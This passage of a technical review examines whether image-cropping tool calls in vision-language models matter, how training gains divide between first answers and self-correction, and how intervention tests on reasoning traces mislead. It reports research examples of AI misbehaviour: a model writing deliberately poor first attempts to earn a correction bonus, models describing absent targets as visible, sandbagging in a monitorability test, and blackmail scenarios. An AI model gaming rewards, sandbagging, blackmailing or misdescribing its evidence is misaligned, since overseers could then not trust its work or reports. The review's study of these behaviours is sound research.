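| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% (−0.2) | 58.6% (+2.0) | 4.2% (−0.9) | 24.1% (+3.5) | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% (−0.5) | 70.7% (−0.2) | 3.1% (−0.1) | 20.9% (+7.6) | +6.9 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% (−0.3) | 34.6% (+1.9) | 9.9% (+0.6) | 45.0% (+3.3) | +5.5 |

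Wang and colleagues conclude that the tool's benefit is concentrated in a calibrated minority of traces. This describes Qwen3-VL-8B well but Mini-o3 much less well, because Mini-o3's gain per trace was 7.3 points in the calibrated group, 5.5 in the group that called the tool without looking and 5.9 in the group that looked without planning. Mini-o3's calibrated traces contributed most of the gain mainly because there were more of them.

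Some of the concentration also comes from how the groups are defined. A trace can be calibrated only if at least one crop moved the model towards the right answer, so the group selects questions on which the tool helped. If every crop pushed the model towards a wrong answer, the trace has no gain of 0.01 or more and counts as calling without looking, although the model clearly did look. Among the traces that Qwen3-VL-8B got wrong, even the most helpful crop had an average gain of −0.43. V* has few such traces, but excluding them from the calibrated group makes that group look better.

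The result does not depend much on the exact thresholds. When Wang and colleagues varied the certainty threshold between 0.80 and 0.99, the calibrated group's contribution stayed positive, though for Mini-o3 it fell to 2.0 of the 5.5 points at the loosest setting. Results were similar on HR-Bench-4K, a set of 800 questions about very large images.

The wording of the traces supports the label "calling without looking". In about 58% of traces with this label, the model had already stated its final answer before the call, compared with about 28% of calibrated traces. Many of these crops were therefore checks of a candidate answer, and the returned image had no measurable effect on that answer.

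### What the text of a call can contribute

If a crop often adds little, the gain may come from the text of the call, in which the model names the object it is looking for and says where it is. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 65,000 traces. One copy received its crops. The other wrote the same kinds of calls but always received a line of text saying that the image had been skipped. Because the second copy was trained without crops, testing it without them could not lower its scores by presenting an unfamiliar input.

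The copy without images scored 78.0% on V*, against 78.5% for the copy with them, but averaged slightly higher over six benchmarks, at 71.2% against 69.8%. In another test, a different model saw each question and the text written before the crop, but no image. It answered 73.1% correctly, compared with 73.5% with the image alone and 51.2% with the question alone. The text may have included details from the photograph, which the model that wrote it had already seen.

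The training comparison has a serious limitation. The original model, answering directly with no tool and no extra training, scored 80.6% on V* and averaged 73.9% over the six benchmarks, more than either fine-tuned copy. The crops had not improved on direct answering, so removing them could hardly lower scores much. Shao and colleagues restrict their claim to current training data and benchmarks, and say future tasks may need the returned images.

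*VisualNeedle* (2026) describes such a task, a benchmark of searches in crowded scenes. Blurring the crops or replacing them with black images lowered accuracy. Random crops, including ones chosen to leave out the target, did not reproduce the gains from true crops. Whether the returned evidence matters thus depends on the questions as well as on the model.

### Crops that contain the target

A simpler test is to check whether the crop shows the object in question. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge whether each crop clearly showed anything its question mentioned. A trace passed if any of its crops did. Among V* questions that the models answered correctly, 57% of DeepEyes's traces and 43% of Pixel Reasoner's passed. In the rest, no crop contained the object, so the right answer must have come from the full photograph, the wording of the options or a guess.

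This test needs no access to a model's probabilities, but the model may not use a crop that contains the target. Hou and colleagues therefore also perturbed all returned images on V* and recorded what changed. They masked the crops, replaced them with noise or a random crop, or removed them. The table shows the range over these four perturbations, as a share of traces.

| Model | Reasoning changed | Later calls changed | Final answer changed |
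|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Reasoner | 16.8% to 39.7% | 2.6% to 18.3% | 1.0% to 4.2% |
| DeepEyes | 2.6% to 6.3% | 0% to 0.5% | 4.7% to 5.8% |
| CodeV | 79.2% to 90.1% | 24.1% to 50.8% | 8.0% to 9.6% |

Hou and colleagues trained a model, CodeV, to use its crops better. They first fine-tuned it on 333,000 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning with a reward for the right answer and a smaller one for useful crops. A second model judged the crops from only the question and the tool's output, so CodeV could not earn the extra reward with persuasive reasoning. About 80% of CodeV's correct answers on V* came with a crop that contained the target, and its accuracy was 84.8%, the same as that of DeepEyes.

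CodeV's reasoning depended heavily on the returned images, but its final answer changed in fewer than one trace in ten. When a crop was missing or wrong, the model often reached the same answer by reasoning in text or answering directly. Counting changed answers can therefore understate how much a model's reasoning depends on its tools when it can answer the question in other ways.

Another test suggests that the extra reward did not teach CodeV to read its crops accurately. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stopped traces after the first tool call and returned either a crop centered on the target or a random crop without it. They then recorded whether the model's next passage described the target as visible.

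| Model | Claimed to see an absent target | Denied seeing a visible target |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |

DeepEyes's text described the target as visible almost every time, even when the image was entirely black (98.0%), while CodeV's text almost always described it as not visible. CodeV's reward depended on where it cropped, not on how it described the crop, so it could learn to crop the right region and still misdescribe it. These figures cover the first passage after a crop, and CodeV often zoomed again afterward and could still answer correctly.

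### Whether outcome reward causes idle calls

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that outcome-based reinforcement learning produces these habits. A trace that ends in the right answer earns the same reward whether the crop supplied the answer or made no difference, so the reward does not favor traces that depend on the crop. Wang and colleagues say that testing this would require matched training runs that start from the same model, use the same data and differ only in the reward.

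Peng and colleagues ran a similar experiment. For each call, they measured two differences in the probability of the right answer. The first, between the true crop and answering immediately, shows whether the model needed to look. The second, between the true crop and random patches in the same call, shows whether the model used what it saw. They label a call spurious if either difference is too small. In the glove example, a call with a total gain of 0.50 could still be spurious if the sham crop raised the probability just as much.

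Researchers trained two copies of the same fine-tuned model, using the same questions, amount of training and random seed. One copy received a reward only for correct answers. The other also received a bonus for tool calls that passed both tests and a small penalty for all other calls.

| Model | Accuracy on V* | Calls per question | Spurious calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.7% | 2.68 | 88.2% |
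| Reward for correct answers only | 80.1% | 1.84 | 82.1% |
| Reward that also depends on each call | 89.5% | 1.78 | 31.4% |

This is good evidence that rewarding only answer correctness does little to remove spurious calls, and that a different reward can. It does not show that rewarding only correctness creates spurious calls, because 88.2% of calls were already spurious before reinforcement learning began.

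The share of spurious calls also favors the last model, whose reward used the same two differences. Peng and colleagues therefore stopped traces at the first call and compared final accuracy under different returns. With the true crop, the last model's accuracy was 6.8 points higher than when it answered immediately and 11.0 points higher than with a random patch. The other two models were no more accurate with the true crop, or slightly less accurate, than when they answered immediately, and less than two points more accurate than with a random patch.

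The training questions may also be part of the explanation. If a model can answer most of them from the full photograph, it can ignore its crops without losing reward. *R²* (Zhao, Wang and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3-VL-8B's attempts with and without tools on seven benchmarks. Tools clearly helped on at most 12.4% of the questions in any benchmark. Adding a penalty for redundant calls to an otherwise identical training run reduced the number of calls by 12% without changing accuracy.

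Zhao, Zhang and colleagues favor this explanation. When they repeated DeepEyes's training, the share of random crops in which the model claimed to see the target rose from 51.7% to 100%. They then trained their own model, FaithTwI, on questions for which a correct crop still improved its accuracy, updating the selection as the model learned. FaithTwI correctly judged whether the target was in the crop 94.5% of the time, compared with 50.0% for DeepEyes.

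Their ablations, in which they retrained the model without parts of its training, suggest a different cause. Without the question selection and the bonus for correct answers that used no tool, the model still judged 91.9% of crops correctly, even though its reward depended only on the final answer and its format. Without the 1,000 worked examples shown before reinforcement learning, it judged only 51.9% correctly and claimed to see the target in 96.3% of the random crops. Some of those examples showed a first crop that missed the target, text noting the miss, and a second attempt. In this experiment, the model's ability to read a crop depended far more on what it learned before reinforcement learning than on the choice of questions, and rewarding final answers did not destroy that ability.

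## Whether training improves first answers or self-correction

In the FaithTwI experiments, retraining the model without one stage of its training showed when it had learned to read a crop. The source of an accuracy gain can also be unclear. If a model checks its work more after training and gets more answers right, it may have learned to correct itself, or it may be making fewer mistakes in its first answers.

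### Dividing a gain in two

Final accuracy equals first-answer accuracy plus net correction, both before and after training. Subtracting one from the other gives

gain from training = change in first-answer accuracy + change in net correction

An experimenter can get both terms by following the answer through traces written before and after training. Here is an invented example.

| | Before training | After training |
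|---|---|---|
| First answers that are right | 60% | 70% |
| Wrong first answers that the model fixes | 10% | 14% |
| Right first answers that the model spoils | 2% | 2% |
| Traces fixed, as a share of all traces | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Traces spoiled, as a share of all traces | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Net correction | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |
| Final accuracy | 62.8% | 72.8% |

The split assigns all ten points to first answers, although the model now fixes wrong first answers 1.4 times as often. After training, only 30 traces in 100 start with a wrong answer, down from 40, so the higher fix rate applies to fewer traces. The model also has more right first answers that it could change to wrong ones.

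If the fix rate had stayed at 10%, net correction would have fallen to 1.6 points and final accuracy would have been 71.6%, so by this measure better correction added 1.2 points. If the fix rate had risen while first answers stayed at 60%, better correction would have added 1.6 points. The figures differ because the value of better correction depends on how many first answers are wrong, so neither is the single right one.

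If the rates at which the model corrects wrong answers and spoils right ones stay the same, each extra point of first-answer accuracy lowers net correction by the sum of the two rates, which is 0.12 points with the rates from before training. If net correction holds steady while first answers improve, that suggests the model corrects wrong answers more often, spoils right ones less often, or both.

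A model can seem to have learned to correct itself when its first answers have only got worse. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), on training models to write code that reproduces a chart, describes a reward with a bonus for improving on the first attempt. The model learned to write extremely poor first attempts to earn the bonus. Such a model would score very well on net correction.

Reports should therefore give first-answer accuracy, the fix rate and the spoil rate, before and after training. The fix rate is hard to compare across training, because training removes the easier errors first. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that the strongest of three models corrected the smallest share of its errors, 17%, while the other two corrected shares 1.6 to 1.7 times as large. The suggested reason is that a stronger model's remaining errors are deeper. This evidence is thin, because the strongest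 model made only 30 errors and corrected about five. But the possibility is a good reason to measure the fix rate on a fixed set of problems as well as on the problems the model currently gets wrong.

### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on mathematics

Kang and colleagues applied the split to two models that had gone through reinforcement learning, comparing each with the model it started from.

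| Model | Gain in first-answer accuracy | Gain through reflection |
|---|---|---|
| MiroMind-M1-RL-32B | 4.6 points | 0.3 points |
| MiroMind-M1-RL-7B | 7.7 points | 0.1 points |

Nearly all of the improvement came from better first answers. Kang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly improves the first attempt rather than the quality of later reflections. The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second does not follow from the split. At the rates in the invented example, a 7.7-point rise in first-answer accuracy would have lowered net correction by about 0.9 points. Net correction instead rose by 0.1 points, so the 7-billion-parameter model probably became slightly better at correcting the errors it still made. Both starting models had already learned to imitate long reasoning traces, so the comparison does not show how reinforcement learning affects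 a model that has never reflected.

A fine-tuning experiment gives better control over what the model learns from. Kang and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the traces they had cut at the first to the sixth candidate answer, with a separate 28-million-token training set for each cut. Traces cut at the sixth answer are longer, so that set covered 3,405 questions, compared with 6,754 for the set cut at the first.

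Models trained on the longer traces did better, despite seeing half as many questions. With traces from Qwen3-8B, the average gain was 4.05 points, of which 3.75 came from first answers and 0.3 directly from reflection, even though the trained models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per trace. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, the gain was 3.8 points, with 2.65 from first answers and 1.15 from reflection. Most of the gain therefore came from first answers, but reflection accounted for 7% of it with the Qwen3-8B traces and 30% with the DeepSeek-R1 traces.

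Perhaps these training traces contained too few real corrections for the models to learn from. To test this, Kang and colleagues found about 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had written both a trace with at least one corrective reflection and a trace whose candidate answers were all correct. They built five training sets from the same problems, varying how many of the traces were corrective. The fix rate in the next table is per candidate answer, not per trace.

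| Corrective traces in training | Llama accuracy | Llama fix rate | Qwen accuracy | Qwen fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.9% | 5.0% | 44.1% | 4.1% |
| 25% | 26.2% | 5.9% | 44.8% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 27.3% | 5.8% | 43.1% | 4.5% |
| 75% | 25.6% | 5.0% | 44.4% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 26.6% | 5.3% | 44.1% | 3.6% |

Neither accuracy nor the fix rate changes in a consistent direction. A model trained on thousands of successful corrections was no better at correcting errors than one trained on thousands of checks with nothing to correct.

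But all five sets contained many checks, so the experiment varied whether the checks succeeded, not whether the model learned to check. Tsui's results with "Wait" suggest that the habit of checking matters separately from the ability to correct errors, since models with little exposure to error correction often had that ability but rarely used it. Fine-tuning on a corrective trace also trains the model to write the wrong answer that comes before the correction.

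Kang and colleagues suggest that training on traces with several reflections may improve a model's first answers because these traces often solve the same problem in several ways, and this variety helps the model generalize. They present this as a hypothesis, and their experiments do not test it. One test would compare traces that reflect by trying new methods with traces of equal length that repeat the original method. If variety explains the improvement, the traces that repeat the method should help less.

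*Learning from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) explains a similar pattern differently, proposing that a model that learns to correct an error also learns to avoid it. Its method trains a model on corrected versions of the model's own mistakes. Compared with GRPO, this raised both the share of problems solved directly, without reflection, and the share of attempted corrections that succeeded. Kang and colleagues' result is some evidence against this explanation, because corrective traces improved accuracy no more than confirmatory ones, although the corrective traces came from another model and contained that model's mistakes. The share solved directly can also rise because the model stops reflecting on problems it was already getting right.

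Training on self-correction can produce modest gains. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes a two-stage method that first trains a model to prefer right steps to wrong ones, then trains it to flag and replace a wrong step. Averaged over seven models, accuracy rose by 1.1 points on MATH and 0.7 on GSM8K, or slightly more when a stronger model explained the errors. Without the first stage, one Qwen2-7B model scored 53.1% on MATH, down from 53.9% before any of this training. The model seems to have needed to learn to take better steps before it could benefit from the correction stage.

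The same work compares the method with two earlier ones on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 50.4% on MATH to begin with.

| Training method | Accuracy on MATH | Share of wrong steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LEMMA | 48.5% | 49.9% |
| S²R | 48.7% | 54.6% |
| Two-stage method | 51.0% | 33.2% |
| Two-stage method with explanations | 51.7% | 35.9% |

The two methods that flagged the most errors left the model less accurate than before. Flagging errors only helps if the model then fixes them and leaves correct steps alone, and the number of flagged errors doesn't measure either of these.

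### Training against a proof checker

The models that Kang and colleagues studied could consult only their own reasoning. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models that could also consult a program verifier, software that checks whether a program meets a formal specification for every possible input. To pass, the model must supply annotations that help the verifier complete the proof, such as statements that stay true each time a loop runs. In "annotation repair", the model receives the code and writes only the annotations. In "code generation", it writes both. When a proof fails, the verifier reports which requirement it could not prove and where.

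One printed trace shows the model correcting a loop annotation in a program that checks whether a value occurs exactly once in a list. The model first claimed that the running count never exceeds one, which the verifier could not prove. The model then identified the error, which was that a value occurring twice takes the count to two, and replaced the claim with one linking the count to the program's yes-or-no result. Its fourth submission passed.

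George Ma and colleagues compared the first quarter of the test attempts made during each training run with the last quarter. They report the largest improvement in recovery, the share of attempts that ended in a verified program after a failed first submission. DafnyBench is a set of short programs, and SWE-Proof is built from changes to real software projects.

| Task | First submission passes, early and late | Recovery after a failure, early and late |
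|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, code generation | 52.8%, 66.9% | 38.2%, 53.7% |
| DafnyBench, annotation repair | 46.8%, 42.9% | 42.9%, 47.2% |
| SWE-Proof, code generation | 58.7%, 82.5% | 27.6%, 89.3% |
| SWE-Proof, annotation repair | 0.7%, 19.4% | 9.1%, 48.8% |

The recovery rate rose by more than the first-submission rate in all four runs. But it is a fix rate, so it can mislead in the way the invented example showed. The share of attempts that recover is the share of first submissions that fail times the recovery rate. Adding the share that pass on the first submission gives approximate final success. Calculated this way, the gains divide as follows.

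| Task | Total gain | From first submissions | From recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, code generation | 13.8 points | +14.1 | −0.3 |
| DafnyBench, annotation repair | 0.2 points | −3.9 | +4.1 |
| SWE-Proof, code generation | 28.0 points | +23.8 | +4.2 |
| SWE-Proof, annotation repair | 49.0 points | +18.7 | +30.3 |

The first row shows the same pattern as the invented example, but with real numbers. The recovery rate rose by 15.5 points, yet recovery contributed slightly less to final success than before because fewer first submissions failed. In SWE-Proof annotation repair, recovery accounted for more than 60% of a very large gain. First submissions almost never passed early in that run, which left many failures to recover from.

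The model recovered from failed first submissions more often partly because it gave up less often. Early in training, it gave up after a failed first submission in 9% to 17% of cases, and late in training it almost never did. But this explains little of the change on SWE-Proof code generation, where the success rate among attempts in which the model submitted again rose from about 33% to 89%.

George Ma and colleagues also tested the trained models on both tasks with three sets of programs that were absent from training. They report the share of successes that needed more than one submission, so the gains can again be split between first and later submissions. First submissions supplied most or all of the gain in five of the six combinations, including 22.6 of 24.5 points for code generation on HumanEval-Dafny. The exception was annotation repair on HumanEval-Dafny, where successes on a first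 submission fell by 3.8 points and later ones rose by 19.3. Successes in annotation repair on DafnyBench also shifted from first submissions to later ones, so the model seems to have learned to use the verifier's feedback to correct its submissions on that kind of task.

The rules favored recovery in one respect, because the environment kept the best submission from each attempt. A later submission could not undo an earlier success, so net correction could not be negative.

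### Rewarding the part of a trace that changed the answer

GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, which may be why it is poor at training self-correction. If a model correctly answers the divisibility question with 47, then reconsiders and ends with 53, the update makes the correct subtraction of 6 less likely along with the change of answer.

Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, propose a method called DASH that divides the trace at each stated answer and scores each segment by where it leads. If A is the score GRPO would give the whole attempt, each token between two stated answers gets

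+|A| × d if the segment ends at a right answer

−|A| × w if it ends at a wrong one

The factor d shrinks each time the model reconfirms the same correct answer, so each repeated check earns less credit. The factor w grows from 1 towards 3 over the segment. Text before the first stated answer gets a much smaller weight. The trace that went from 47 to 53 also gets partial credit for reaching 47.

Lee and colleagues mainly tested a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on four sets of mathematics problems. They found that models trained with GRPO, or its variant Dr. GRPO, remained weak at recovering from wrong intermediate answers, even where their accuracy had improved. Adding DASH often raised the recovery rate.

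| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 46.1% |
| GRPO | 57.0% | 45.4% |
| GRPO with DASH | 57.5% | 47.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | 58.1% | 50.3% |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 59.5% | 47.5% |

DASH raised accuracy by only 0.5 and 1.3 points, and adding it to Dr. GRPO lowered accuracy on AIME 2025. On two other models, GRPO with DASH scored 1.5 and 4.1 points higher than plain GRPO.

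These results support the claim that ordinary training does not reliably teach correction. They do not show how much of training's effect comes from better first answers and how much from self-correction, because Lee and colleagues report no first-answer accuracy. Their recovery rate also covers only traces that contained a wrong answer, and training changes which traces contain one.

DASH may also work more by protecting right answers than by fixing wrong ones. That would lower the spoil rate, which raises net correction just as a higher fix rate does. In both AIME examples in the paper, the untrained model reached the right answer several times but kept re-checking until it ran out of tokens, while the DASH-trained model checked briefly and stopped. The most important component was the partial credit for traces that had lost a right answer. Without it, average accuracy was 54.6%, below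 the untrained model's.

### Learning to see better or to use the tool better

Models that crop images allow a cleaner comparison, because an experimenter can take the tool away and test the same model again. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, did this at 21 points during training. (This is a different group from the one that trained on the proof checker.) They trained Qwen2.5-VL, which had no earlier training with a cropping tool, and Qwen3-VL, which had some, and rewarded only correct final answers. They divided the gain as follows:

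change in accuracy with the tool = change in accuracy without it + change in the tool's advantage

The first term on the right measures what the model learned to do unaided, which Yan Ma and colleagues call intrinsic capability. They added up the size of each term over time to summarize a whole training run. The tool's share was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL.

Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose both with and without the tool, but it rose faster without it, so the tool's advantage shrank over the run. The 0.22 is calculated with absolute values, so it does not mean that the tool supplied 22% of the gain.

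As a control, Yan Ma and colleagues trained the same two models without the tool. When tested without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL reached 64.4% after this training and 63.6% after training with the tool, while Qwen3-VL reached 67.8% and 68.1%. The gains in unaided accuracy therefore did not come from practice with the tool.

The tool's advantage is calculated in the same way as net correction, as the share of questions the model gets right only with the tool minus the share it gets right only without it. During training, the share lost with the tool fell steadily, while the share gained levelled off in Qwen2.5-VL and declined in Qwen3-VL. Yan Ma and colleagues conclude that the models learned to coexist safely with the tool rather than to master it.

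They also measured how the changing set of errors affected the result. The success rate of tool calls barely improved on questions that the model still failed without the tool, but it rose substantially on questions that the model had failed at the start of training. The second result exaggerates the progress in using the tool because it includes many questions that the model later learned to answer unaided, while the first understates it because only the hardest questions remain. The actual progress presumably lies between the two.

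The authors also examined 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL failed without the tool both before and after training, and still failed with it. The model never called the tool in 271 of them. In a sample of 100 of these, the annotators judged that it should have called the tool in 82. It did call the tool in the other 99 of the 370, but the crop showed the wrong region in 52 cases. In 37 others, the crop contained enough evidence but the model answered wrongly.

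These results cover one tool and six benchmarks, on which the models could answer many questions from the full photograph. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* found that, in this same setting, the tool's benefit was concentrated in a minority of traces. On the crowded scenes of *VisualNeedle*, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 31.2% to 8.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 56.0% to 12.0% when the tool returned black images. If training were evaluated on questions like these, much more of the gain might be attributable to the tool.

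### Why outside feedback may matter

To fix a wrong answer, a model must notice that it is wrong and then repair it. Suppose it notices 20% of its errors and repairs half of those. Its fix rate is 10%, and raising it above 20% requires noticing more errors. If a verifier rejects every wrong program, the model learns of all its errors, and repairing half of them gives a fix rate of 50%. A sound verifier also never rejects a correct program, so the model has no false alarms to act on.

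Recovery improved a lot in the proof-checking runs and little in the mathematics ones, perhaps because a verifier's report gives the model new information, whereas a written reflection relies on the same knowledge that produced the mistake. An image crop is an intermediate case because it gives the model more evidence but doesn't tell it whether its answer is right.

The content of the feedback seems to matter too. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) tested small models that were told only that their answer was wrong and asked to try again. Accuracy rose by 2.45% on average, and some of that came from questions with few options, where ruling out one answer makes the right one easier to guess. The verifier instead names the failed requirement and its location. Location hints must also be reliable, because *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* reports that a model's hints about which step was wrong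 had a negative effect.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the studies differ in many ways besides the feedback. George Ma and colleagues gave partial credit for each requirement that a program met. The same model reached 93.5% on DafnyBench code generation with this reward and 71.0% with a plain pass-or-fail reward, so the reward design had a large effect. Their published comparison does not show how much of that difference came from first submissions and how much from recovery. The SWE-Proof annotation task also had far more failed first submissions than any of the mathematics sets, which alone gives recovery a larger role.

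*RLEF* (2024), which studies code models trained with feedback from running their programs, includes a comparison that can separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of an extra attempt. After a failed attempt, the model receives the test results of a wrong program written for a different problem. Running this comparison on a model before and after training would show how much of any improvement in recovering from failed attempts depends on reading the feedback.

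### Checks that come before the first answer

The split counts everything before the first stated answer, including any checks, as part of getting that answer right. In version B of the divisibility example, the loop counts as a correction because the model has already stated 53. If training taught the model to run the same loop before stating any answer, its first answer would be 47. The split would then record a gain in first-answer accuracy and a loss in net correction, although the check itself would be the same. Outcome reward does not depend on whether the check comes before or after the first answer, so training could easily move checks in this way.

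In the proof-checking environment, models could run the verifier on a draft without submitting it, so a program that passed on its first submission may have failed several times in private. In code generation, a second model could also finish the proof of a submitted program, and the environment kept the better of the two scores. "First submission passes" therefore measures something closer to the result of checking and repair than to a first attempt. Withholding the private verification step early and late in training would show how much of the improvement in first submissions depends on it.

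For reasoning in text, one result points the other way. In the fine-tuning experiment, the models trained on more reflections wrote about as many tokens before their first answer as the others, so their better first answers did not come from longer working. They could still have used those tokens differently, making fewer false starts and checking more intermediate results. To find out, an experimenter would have to take traces from before and after training and alter the checks that come before the first answer, one at a time.

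## Ways an intervention test can mislead

Altering checks one at a time shows their effect only if the experimenter can separate it from other causes of a changed answer. The most common of these is chance. A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so it can give different answers when it continues twice from the same text.

### Answers that change without an edit

Suppose a model reads version A of the divisibility example up to its check, then answers 47 in 96% of samples and 53 in the rest. Two answers sampled from that text will differ about 8% of the time (2 × 0.96 × 0.04), even with no edit. If an experimenter then edits the check and 10% of the new answers differ from the old ones, the edit accounts for only about 2 of those 10 percentage points.

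A model's final answer can change between samples even when the text is unedited, so a flip rate with no baseline makes verification steps that have no effect look influential. A resampling control corrects for this: the experimenter also resamples from the unedited text and subtracts that flip rate from the one measured after the edit.

Subtracting flip rates can also hide an effect. If only two answers are possible, let *p* be the share of samples that give 47 before the edit and *q* the share after it. The edited flip rate then exceeds the unedited one by

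(2p − 1) × (p − q)

Subtracting the flip rate between unedited runs from the flip rate after an edit can hide the edit's effect when the model is uncertain. Suppose the model answers either 47 or 53, and the share of 47s is p before the edit and q after it. The difference in flip rates is then (2p − 1)(p − q). With p = 0.96, the first factor is 0.92, so the difference is close to the actual change in the share of 47s. With p = 0.5, the first factor is zero, so the flip rate stays at 50% even if the edit makes the model answer 53 every time. Comparing the share of 47s before and after the edit, 50% against 0%, reveals the effect. This matters for tests of checks because checks seem to change answers mainly when the model is uncertain.

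Some experimenters remove the deliberate randomness by always taking the model's most probable next word. Pan and Pan (2026) used this setting in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* and kept the first response when a company's servers still returned different responses to the same request.

Chance differences are more misleading when an experimenter tests many steps and then studies the ones with the largest effects. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) describes this problem in OpenAI's tests, which compare 30 samples with an intervention to 30 without. On a question that the model gets right half the time, the difference between two such groups has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. If none of the 200 steps in a trace had any effect, about five would still pass a threshold of 1.96 standard errors,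 with measured effects averaging about 30 points.

Guan and colleagues use 60% of the samples to decide whether a case shows an effect and the other 40% to measure it, so that a lucky run in the first part cannot inflate the measurement. The split exposed a false result of their own. In a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately answers wrongly, the behavior had seemed to become harder to detect from the model's reasoning late in training. With the split, fewer than 10% of the cases after about training step 600 showed a usable effect, so the apparent decline in detectability came from noise.

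### Text the model would not have written

An edit can also change the answer, or fail to change it, because it does not fit the surrounding text. For example, the sentence "Counting them one by one also gives 46" would be out of place after a correct calculation of 47. The model may ignore or correct the sentence, leading the experimenter to underestimate how much an ordinary check matters. The sentence may also cause the model to make new mistakes, leading to an overestimate.

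Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy if not. They compared the two in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. In each, they inserted sentences that expressed doubt, a pause or an ethical concern. They wrote the off-policy sentences by hand, or took them from another model or from a different reasoning trace by the same model. For the on-policy sentences, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model and kept those with the intended meaning.

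The off-policy sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing. The on-policy ones had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the behavior. Sentences the same model wrote in other traces had no more effect than handwritten ones, so matching the model's style was not enough to change the behavior much.

Off-policy and on-policy sentences differed less in their immediate effects. In the blackmail scenario, the model changed its plan in the next 128 characters after 62% to 65% of the off-policy sentences and 67% of the on-policy ones. The model must often have returned to its original plan after an off-policy sentence, which a test covering only the next few sentences would miss. These were decisions about blackmail and whistleblowing, so the gap may be a different size in mathematics.

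An inserted step can be off-policy even when another model writes it to imitate the tested model. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), one intervention has a second model write the next step of a solution in the first person, with an opening such as "I need to". The step may sound natural, but by Macar and colleagues' definition it is off-policy unless the tested model could have taken it.

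Sampling the replacement from the model also has a limit. If the model would almost never miscount the multiples, a reasonable number of samples will not contain a false count, and the experimenter has to write one. The experimenter then also needs a placebo edit that keeps the count the same, such as changing the sentence to "Listing them one at a time also gives 47". If the answer changes as often after this edit as after the false count, the model is reacting to the edit itself rather than to the number. Falsified tool returns mostly avoid this problem because the model never writes tool returns, but the false value still has to be plausible.

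*VERS* (2026) describes an experiment with an unedited control and a placebo. The researchers edit the model's internal activations, not its text. Software describes the model's internal state in words, the researchers change the description to express doubt or a wish to continue, and the software converts the change into a vector. They add the vector at one paragraph break and record how often the next paragraph opens with doubt. They test two breaks in each of 200 correct traces.

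| Added at the break | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a paragraph beginning "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |
| Edit towards doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit towards continuing | 6.5% | 74.2% |

The 8.8% in the first row comes entirely from resampling, since the model had not expressed doubt at these points in the original traces. The rate with the edit towards doubt was 26 points higher than with no edit and 29 points higher than with the random vector, so the effect clearly depended on the edit's meaning.

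The edit towards continuing shows why the random-vector placebo is useful. Before ordinary paragraphs, the edit lowered the rate by 2.3 points, but so did the random vector. Before "Wait", the edit lowered it by 22 points, while the random vector lowered it by only 2. The researchers kept the edits weak because even the control edits suppressed doubt at greater strengths. The experiment measures whether a check begins but not whether it changes the answer.

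### Steps that have a substitute

Deleting a step reveals little about its effect if another part of the trace can make the same correction. Suppose that in version B the loop would correct the 53 in 90% of attempts, and a later reading of the question would independently correct it in 80%. With both present, the model ends with 47 in 98% of attempts.

| What the experimenter removes | Share ending with 47 | Loss |
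|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | |
| The loop | 80% | 18 points |
| The later reading | 90% | 8 points |
| Both | 0% | 98 points |

The losses from removing each step separately add up to 26 points, but removing both steps together lowers accuracy by 98 points. An experimenter who deletes one step at a time would wrongly conclude that the model depends little on checking. The 18-point loss does correctly measure how much accuracy a user would lose by dropping only the loop.

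In the blackmail scenario, all types of sentence seemed about equally influential until Macar and colleagues counted only continuations in which the model never returned to the deleted idea. Their method accounts for the model repeating that idea, but it does not remove a different check that reaches the same result.

This problem can be addressed by removing steps together as well as one at a time, or by adding the sufficiency test used in the True-Thinking Score. The sufficiency test covers only part of the problem, because it damages earlier steps and discards later ones.

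### Forced guesses and unwritten reasoning

Truncation and the True-Thinking Score both make the model answer at a point where it would have kept writing, so the experimenter may record a guess that the model would have abandoned in its next sentence.

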